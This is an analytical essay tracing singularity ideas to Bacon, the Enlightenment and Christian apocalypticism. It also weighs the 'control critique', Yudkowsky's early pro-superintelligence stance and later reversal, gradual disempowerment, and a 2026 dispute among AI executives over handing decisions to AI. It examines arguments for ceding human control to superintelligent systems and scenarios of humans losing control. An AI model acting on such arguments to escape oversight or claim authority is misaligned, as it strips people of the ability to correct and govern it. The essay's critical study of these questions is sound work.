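| Laplace | Only a vast imaginary mind, which nobody builds | No | No | No |

The columns for AI and the virtual variant are almost empty. The French philosopher Denis Diderot came closer to these ideas in *D'Alembert's Dream* (1769), where he speculated that someone might take a brain apart and put it together again later, and that sophisticated machines might have minds. But none of these writers anticipated an intelligence explosion.

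### How progress came to seem certain

The historian Ada Palmer (2016), in *On Progress and Historical Change*, says that Bacon "invented progress", which she thinks was more basic than predicting particular inventions. Earlier thinkers knew that societies changed. The Roman poet Lucretius described how new inventions had made life more luxurious and more violent, but he did not expect the future to be fundamentally different. Medieval Christians saw history as God's plan. Renaissance scholars hoped to recover what Rome had lost, and perhaps to paint and build a little better than the Romans. Bacon proposed that people could deliberately make life easier for each generation, indefinitely.

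He had no successful science to point to, so he argued from religion that a good God would not have given people the desire for a better world without also giving them the means to achieve it, which was reason. According to Palmer, science then took about two hundred years to improve daily life much.

Bacon thought progress depended on effort. Palmer argues that the idea of progress happening by itself came later, when people began to use the word for unplanned changes as well. This matters for the control critique because people who believe progress is inevitable have no need to control the future. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, finds both attitudes in his own movement. In *Problems of Transhumanism* (2010), he argues that transhumanism inherited the Enlightenment's faith in inevitable progress along with a scientific outlook that gives no grounds for that faith.

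Hughes provides the best documents linking this wish to the Enlightenment. Greg Burch told a transhumanist conference in 2001 that the movement was ready to "continue the program of the Enlightenment". In 2002 Max More expected a rapid change from human to posthuman but denied that it was inevitable, saying that history since the Enlightenment had made him wary of claims of inevitability. In 2009 Hughes and other board members of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ revised the movement's declaration, adding that "not all change is progress" and calling for urgent work on improving human foresight.

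These statements show that leading transhumanists see themselves as heirs of the Enlightenment. They are weaker evidence of where the ideas came from, because people can claim predecessors after forming their views. Hughes also overstates Condorcet's predictions when he writes that Condorcet expected humanity to conquer all inequality and even death. Condorcet thought some inequality would remain and denied that people would become immortal.

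In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), Philippe Verdoux, a pen name of the philosopher Émile Torres, attacks the belief in progress. Verdoux calls it the "central dogma" of most transhumanists and relates it to the Enlightenment habit of treating progress as self-evident. Verdoux argues that technology keeps creating new ways for humanity to destroy itself, that believers count the problems it solves but not the ones it causes, and that hunter-gatherers were healthier and had more leisure than most people do now.

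The point about counting solutions is the most persuasive. Kurzweil has discussed using tiny police robots to stop other tiny robots from eating the living world. If the police robots worked, people would be about as safe as they were before anyone built the dangerous ones, but a historian who counted only solutions would record an advance.

Verdoux's evidence of growing danger is less convincing. Verdoux cites a rise from one or two categories of risk to humanity's survival before 1945 to 23 today, but the number depends on how finely the list divides the risks, and four of the 23 are "something unforeseen". Verdoux also cites expert estimates of the chance of extinction, including 30 percent over 500 years and 50 percent within this century. As constant annual risks, these are about 0.07 and 0.7 percent, and guesses that differ tenfold can't establish a trend. Despite these objections,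 Verdoux supports transhumanism as the least dangerous available course.

Palmer explains why historians are wary of stories that lead to a fixed destination. Such stories sort people in the past into heroes who helped bring about the present and villains who resisted it, and leave out anyone with other interests. Her example is Marsilio Ficino, a Renaissance philosopher who wanted to use Plato's kind of reason to heal the soul. He fits neither side of a supposed battle between faith and reason.

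A search for the ancestors of the singularity can go wrong in the same way. Someone who reads *New Atlantis* only for its life-prolonging drinks will miss the long ceremony in honour of a father with many living descendants, the praise of chastity and the fellows' daily prayers. Bacon and Godwin seem to belong to a single tradition only to a reader who already knows what to look for, since Bacon's ideal society celebrates large families and Godwin's immortals have no children.

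### Expecting the end of the world

In the traditional Christian account of the end times, Christ returns, judges the living and the dead, and begins a new kingdom. Bacon drew on this tradition too. *And Knowledge Shall Be Increased* (Feingold, 2013) shows that he defended science with a verse from the Book of Daniel, which foretells that in the last days many will travel to and fro and knowledge will increase. Bacon thought both parts were coming true together in the "autumn of the world", as ships opened up the globe and scholars made new discoveries.

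The evidence for a religious origin here is as good as any on the other side, since Bacon cited the verse himself. But he read it as an assurance that learning would flourish, not as a warning that events would overwhelm people, and he saw mastering nature as part of what prophecy had promised.

Hughes reports an older argument by the historian Carl Becker that faith in progress was largely Christian expectation in secular form. If that is right, religious ideas may have reached transhumanism through the Enlightenment, and its religious and Enlightenment origins partly overlap. But Hughes notes that in the usual Christian story little changes until the end, whereas Enlightenment writers expected continual improvement. Kurzweil's smooth curves resemble the Enlightenment pattern, while Vinge's sudden break is closer to the Christian one.

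In his comment for Hanson's 1998 symposium, the physicist and novelist David Brin used the term "techno-transcendentalism" for the modern hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill, as people have always hoped to do through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. His examples include Marxism, eugenics, the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter, and space colonies. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for existing society. Yet he thought a singularity highly likely, because weapons of mass destruction were spreading and the alternative was "too awful to accept". If the alternative is awful, that is a reason to work against it, but not evidence that it won't happen.

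Goode (2019), in *Singularity*, a chapter in a reference book on futures studies, likewise finds "rather ancient ways of thinking" behind an apparently futuristic idea. Goode's references include *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray's history of attempts to use science to escape death. Gray describes Victorian investigators who looked for evidence of an afterlife in séances, and Russian revolutionaries who hoped that technology would defeat death. These cases show that people without conventional faith have asked science for what religion used to promise. They are most relevant to uploading and longer life, and least relevant to Good's argument, which doesn't promise anyone survival.

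The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) takes the comparison furthest. It describes a pattern in Western thought since the Enlightenment of putting human beings in God's place. In this account, which casts Kurzweil as the prophet, people create an undying, all-knowing mind that spreads throughout the universe, then withdraw like a hidden God and leave the universe to it.

The essay's most specific evidence concerns what survives death. According to the essay, the same mind lives on in Judaism, Christianity and Islam, while in Hinduism and Buddhism personality does not carry over from one life to the next. Kurzweil promises that the same mind will survive, as the Near Eastern religions do. The similarity is real, but it has a simpler explanation: people who fear death usually want to survive as themselves. The essay offers no evidence that Kurzweil took the idea from scripture.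 It also says that asking whether his predictions are accurate misunderstands prophecy, though many of them have dates and people have scored them for accuracy.

A few believers have made the religious connection themselves. Hughes mentions the futurist John Smart, who linked accelerating change to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's belief that humanity would converge on a divine "Omega Point". Many others reject the comparison and say they rely on evidence. The documents favour an Enlightenment origin for the present-day movement, at least for its interest in longer life and human enhancement, while the case for a religious origin rests mainly on resemblance. No comparable documents link the intelligence explosion to either origin, and Good presented it as an inference about machines.

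### Mastering events or being overtaken by them

The two ancestries lead to opposite criticisms. People who inherit the Enlightenment's hopes are likely to be overconfident and to plan for events that nobody can foresee or steer, while those who inherit the expectation of an apocalypse are likely to be passive, because they believe the great event will come whatever people do. If both groups expected superintelligence in 2030, the first would try to change what it did, and the second would try to be among those it spared.

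Apocalyptic belief does not always make people passive. In an earlier essay, Hughes listed four errors it encourages: certainty of utopia, certainty of disaster, fatalism, and faith that particular people or actions will save everyone. He attributed optimism and fatalism to Kurzweil's followers. He found faith in saviours among some supporters of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who believed their work on friendly AI would prevent an apocalypse. People with that belief work hard, but they may overestimate their influence as badly as any Enlightenment planner did.

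Vinge's version differs from the Christian one in what people can know beforehand. In the Gospel of Matthew, nobody knows the day or the hour, but believers know what the outcome will be. Vinge gave rough dates but did not say what the outcome would be, while Kurzweil predicts both the dates and the outcome.

Palmer describes a middle position, in which people can influence the future but not control it. Every year her students at the University of Chicago play cardinals, monarchs and minor officials in a simulated papal election of the 1490s, then fight the war that follows. In the first four runs, the same few powerful cardinals were always the leading candidates and one of them usually won, but the war was different every time. Each winner also owed his victory partly to a minor official who had passed on a useful rumour at the right moment.

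Palmer compares the players to people below a dam that is about to break, who can't hold back the water but can dig channels for it. None of her students could predict or prevent the war, but most of those who worked to protect something spared it the worst of the damage. Palmer designed the game, so its results partly reflect the money, armies and allies she gave each player, though she reports finding the same pattern in historical sources.

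## Whether the four variants share that wish, and whether it counts against them

Even if the wish to master the future does come from the Enlightenment, people who expect a singularity could still be right. The control critique therefore makes a further accusation, that they are trying to master a future which, by their own account, nobody can foresee. At full strength, the argument runs:

1. Each variant turns an open part of human life into an engineering problem. In the AI variant this is intelligence, in the transhuman variant the body, in the virtual variant the environment, and in the escape-velocity variant death.
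2. Each variant also announces a point at which foresight ends.
3. Nobody can master what nobody can foresee.
4. People who hold these views are therefore seeking a mastery that they themselves declare impossible.
5. The likeliest reason for holding such views is a wish for mastery rather than evidence.

No single author is known to have made this argument about all four variants. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Will technology help us transcend the human condition* comes closest. It describes the hope that the physical and virtual worlds will merge and make human empowerment complete, but says this may be "nothing but wishful thinking". If a singularity makes the world radically different from everything we know, we have no good reason to expect anything in particular after it, including empowerment. The Kenyon Review's essay offers something like the last step, since it values the idea mainly,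 and perhaps only, as an expression of an age's hopes and anxieties.

The critique doesn't depend on what technology can do. Someone who stops saving for old age because they expect machines to provide for everyone soon is relying on a forecast, so they can't also claim that nothing about that period can be known.

### What supporters of each variant hope to control

"Control" can mean control over one's own life or over the course of history. A patient who gets a new heart gains some control over their own life but none over history.

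The escape-velocity variant clearly expresses a wish for the first kind. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's promise that people will "live as long as we want." But de Grey denies that foresight ends at his threshold, so the second premise is false for this variant.

The wish is just as open in the transhuman variant. Max More's *Extropian Principles* of 1998, which Hughes quotes, called for "the removal of political, cultural, biological, and psychological limits" on what people can make of themselves. The Fortnightly Review (2010) quotes Kurzweil's view that humans are by nature the species that tries to reach beyond its current limitations. Kurzweil also argues that technology has advanced steadily through wars and depressions and that nothing will stop it. People who think this way may expect great power over their own bodies and minds, but they can't expect much say in whether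 the change happens.

In the virtual variant, people could choose their surroundings and even their bodies. But they could have far less control over their own lives than biological people do, because whoever ran the hardware could pause, copy or delete them. Most of Hanson's ems also work for wages close to the cost of their computers.

The AI variant fits the first premise least well. Good did want people to keep control, since he wrote that the machine would be their last invention only if it were docile. But Vinge described a runaway "beyond any hope of control", and *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the singularity as the point from which AI's development is beyond human control and hard to predict. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) criticizes many analyses for treating people as passive observers once AI can improve itself.

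Even Vinge's hopeful scenario leaves nobody in charge. In an essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention, later attached to his replies to critics, Vinge compared future minds to bacteria and companies. Bacteria exchange genes, so a solution can survive even when the cells that found it lose out, and a failed company's knowledge can pass to other firms. He imagined minds that merge to work on a hard problem and then split into smaller ones. Competition among them would be less cruel than among animals, but the persistent self would disappear, so nobody would remain to enjoy having mastered the future.

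| Variant | What supporters hope to control | Whether they think foresight ends |
|---|---|---|
| AI | How the first machines behave, for Good | Largely, for Vinge |
| Transhuman | Their own bodies and minds | Only for people who stay unenhanced, for Kurzweil |
| Virtual | Their surroundings | No, for Hanson, who thinks it fades gradually |
| Escape velocity | Death from ageing | No, for de Grey |

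Each premise is true of some people, but the two are seldom true of the same person. Kurzweil promises the most control and thinks enhanced people will keep up with events, while Vinge announced a limit to foresight and expected events to escape control. The critique applies fully only to someone who accepts both Kurzweil's promises and Vinge's limit to foresight.

### Yudkowsky's allegiance to the singularity

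The critique fits Yudkowsky's contribution to Hanson's 1998 symposium least well. He warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He didn't know whether superintelligences would improve people or take them apart for their atoms, but he would side with the superintelligences if he had to choose.

He could not work out what the ultimate good was, but he reasoned that minds far more intelligent than people should be better at working it out, more likely to be moved by it and better able to bring it about. He concluded that the best thing people could do was to create such minds. If these minds exterminated humanity, he wrote, their reasons would be so compelling that the victims would agree if they were as intelligent. He also told programmers never to try to control an AI except with "truthful logic", because an AI could give the words in an imposed goal a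 meaning nobody had intended.

This is a wish to hand over control, though Yudkowsky did want to hurry the event along, and his T-shirts named 2005 as a target date. If a defender of the critique counted giving power away as a wish for mastery too, no attitude to the future could be evidence against the critique.

Vinge felt a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's essay and distrusted the essay for that reason. He noticed that it presented the singularity as both good and almost inevitable. That combination had driven many of the most successful ideologies, whether or not they were true, though he added that such claims are sometimes true.

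Yudkowsky later rejected the reasoning. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, on the website Read the Sequences, he reconstructs the argument he had been using since 1997. He had reasoned that either life has a meaning, which a superintelligence could discover, or it has none and all outcomes are equally worthless. He left the second case out of the calculation because nothing anyone did would make a difference.

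Suppose there is an even chance that a moral truth exists and would bind any superintelligence, and that building one is worth 100 in that case. If every outcome in the other case counts as zero, building is worth 50 on average. But people would prefer to live even if no moral truth restrained the machine. If their deaths count as −1,000 in that case, the average falls to −450. With these figures, building would be worthwhile only if the chance that morality binds the machine were above 91 percent.

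Yudkowsky noticed this gap in 2000, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, on the same site. It occurred to him that some people might want an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute, was probably one of them. The flaw looked small, but fixing it meant working out how to give a machine a morality. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out design features intended to make an AI benevolent.

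Yudkowsky fully reversed his position in late 2002, when he looked again at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he explains that he had believed the singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong, provided humanity survived long enough to reach it. He compares this to teenagers who don't wear seat belts because a crash isn't real to them. He also gave up the argument that researchers must hurry to beat less careful rivals, since finishing first is no help if the design would kill everyone. He concluded that he should not go ahead "until I know positively that the ground is safe."

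The reversal rests on a claim defended in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, a mind could fully understand what people mean by "right" and have no interest in doing it. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* mentions an opposing tradition, associated with Kant, in which more rational beings understand morality better and are better able to act on it. Philosophers have not settled the question, but an AI developer who is unsure of the answer still has reason to be cautious.

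The order of events fits the critique poorly. Yudkowsky trusted technology most when he wanted to hand over control. He wanted people to choose an AI's goals only after he began to doubt that it would choose good ones by itself. By his own account, his realisation in 2002 broke the enthusiasm for technology he had grown up with. Someone can therefore want control over the future out of fear, with little confidence of achieving it.

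### Whether a wish makes a belief false

Many people who expect a singularity want more control over their lives, and some over history. The usual reply is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. A patient may believe a lump is harmless because the alternative is frightening, but only a biopsy can show whether it is.

Responding to Brin's remarks on transcendence, Vinge wrote that he had probably entered the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met "some kind of inner needs". He thought any researcher who denied having such a bias was at least self-deceiving.

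A person's motives affect how far we should trust what they say. Suppose a man wants so badly to avoid death that he would announce a coming cure for ageing whether or not there was any evidence of one. His announcement gives us no information about whether a cure is coming, so we should ignore it rather than count it as evidence against a cure.

How much a wish counts against a belief depends on what supports the belief. Kurzweil scored his own forecasts using his own judgement of what counts as correct, so his hopes are a good reason to prefer independent scorers. Good's argument relies on premises that anyone can examine, including people who would hate the conclusion. Researchers can also test directly for the influence of wishes, as with the Maes–Garreau law, which probably doesn't hold for human-level AI.

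### How much foresight steering requires

The third premise, that nobody can master what nobody can foresee, is true of complete mastery, but people often influence events they can only partly foresee. Suppose a government must choose between two ways of training a powerful AI, and its advisers can say only that the first has a 20 percent chance of disaster and the second 15 percent. Those estimates give the government enough to choose, even though its advisers know almost nothing about the world that would follow.

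Maxwell's singular points show that influence can be greatest where prediction is hardest. In a passage that Transpolitica quotes, he imagines standing on a watershed, where an imperceptible deviation determines which of two valleys we descend into. An onlooker can't predict which way a ball balanced on the ridge will roll, though a light push would be enough to decide it. Transpolitica concludes that people need to act before an emerging singularity passes beyond human influence.

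People can steer a singularity only if they have some idea of which actions lead to which outcomes, and of which outcomes are better. Weak unpredictability leaves them some of this knowledge, but strong unpredictability would remove all of it, which is why Bostrom thought strong unpredictability left no reason to try to make a singularity go well.

Vinge called thinking ahead "a matter of life and death" if takeoff is soft. In a takeoff lasting ten years, people could notice a mistake in the second year and correct it in the third. In a takeoff lasting a weekend, only preparations made beforehand, with much poorer information, would count. The case for steering is therefore strongest when change is slow enough to watch, which is also when the singularity seems to limit prediction least.

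Choosing not to steer leaves the outcome to whatever forces remain. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing it or anyone wanting that result. Economies and governments have had to serve people reasonably well because they needed people's work and cooperation. As machines become cheaper and better at each job, companies and officials come under pressure to use fewer people, and competitors displace those who refuse. Companies that profit from the change gain more power to influence laws and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people.

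The argument is a forecast about institutions, and governments could interrupt the process at several points, for example by requiring that humans make certain decisions. But it shows that modesty about controlling the future doesn't by itself keep the future open. If ten companies each keep building because they expect the other nine to, they may produce an outcome that none of them chose.

Hutter doubts that people have much freedom here, and asks whether anyone can beat evolutionary forces. He also asks who "we" are when people talk about what we want from a singularity. "We" could mean all humans, or whichever species or government is dominant at the time.

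### Who gets to steer

Critics have turned Hutter's second question into a better objection than the original. They argue that planning for a singularity favours people who claim they can manage the future and pushes aside other futures the public might prefer.

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems. By presenting a possible catastrophe as the main issue, he says, they become "indispensable intermediaries" between civilisation and the thing that might destroy it. Questions about who is accountable for today's systems, such as algorithms that dictate warehouse workers' movements, get less attention. He points out that an American executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models.

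The example gives him some support, although a government can regulate large models and warehouses at the same time. He also wrote in December 2025 that superintelligence "remains theoretical". After a year of AI proofs, that is a weaker reason to give superintelligence little attention, but his point about who benefits from the warnings doesn't depend on that claim. His argument that the guardian's role requires minimal regulation is less convincing, since some of the same executives now ask for international oversight.

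In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology that the public never agreed to. In 2009, under the name Verdoux, Torres had attacked transhumanists' faith in progress. The newer charge is about consent, so it would stand even if all the companies' forecasts were correct.

Claims of inevitability make the problem worse. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) calls Vinge's 1983 column the first published statement that a technological singularity was bound to come. It also cites two conditions Bostrom later set for a posthuman future: that present trends continue indefinitely and that superintelligence is feasible. Laws and budgets affect whether the trends continue, though voters can't do much about whether superintelligence is feasible. The writer Dale Carrico, whom Hughes quotes, distinguishes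 people who profess to believe in progress from people who work for it. He thinks those who treat progress as a natural force often do so to excuse the powerful.

These replies are stronger than the critique they defend, but they require giving up its third premise. If the public ought to choose among futures, people must be able to foresee something about them and influence which one they get. The critics and the planners then agree that people can influence the future, but disagree about who should do it and for whose benefit.

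### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about how much control people should keep. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus, according to people familiar with internal discussions. These employees reportedly thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it could do so safely.

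Supporters of this view argue that once self-driving cars are measurably safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. By the same reasoning, they say, if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. The comparison is weak because people agree on what a crash is and can count crashes, but they disagree about what a government should achieve, so no one could use a measure like the accident rate to show that a machine governs better.

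Mills also listed past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and in 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

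Executives at other companies defended human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Elon Musk repeated his long-held view that superintelligence would reduce people to something like pet Labradors, though he also backs brain implants that might let people keep up with it.

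Amodei responded the same day. According to Castro's Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

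In his reply, Amodei distinguished governing from completing a task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He accepted that AI's role in building its successors may need limits, and that some uses may have to slow down or stop while people adapt to losing jobs. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

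Everyone involved had commercial reasons to choose their words carefully. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mills reported that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash. Their stated positions are also closer than they appear in the headlines. According to Castro, Altman had used the same words that month when he rejected a gradual handover of society's future as a "terrible idea".

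Below the level of chief executives, resignation is more common than desire for mastery. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more. Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, calls such expectations a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Ball argues for keeping people in control of their institutions, and presents this as a personal view.

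All these people expect much the same technology, and some expect it soon, but they differ in whether they want to keep control, share it, give it up or merely survive losing it. So expecting superintelligence doesn't reveal what someone wishes to control, contrary to the critique's assumption.

Amodei's distinction may be hard to maintain. An AI that designs a cancer drug is completing a task, but one that decides which diseases get research money is making a political choice, and many decisions fall between the two. Officials could also lose real control while formally keeping it. A minister who approved 1,000 AI recommendations a day, at 30 seconds each, would work for more than eight hours and understand very few of them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears this kind of loss more than killer robots. He thinks there will still be "clouds and trees and cats", but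 that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science.
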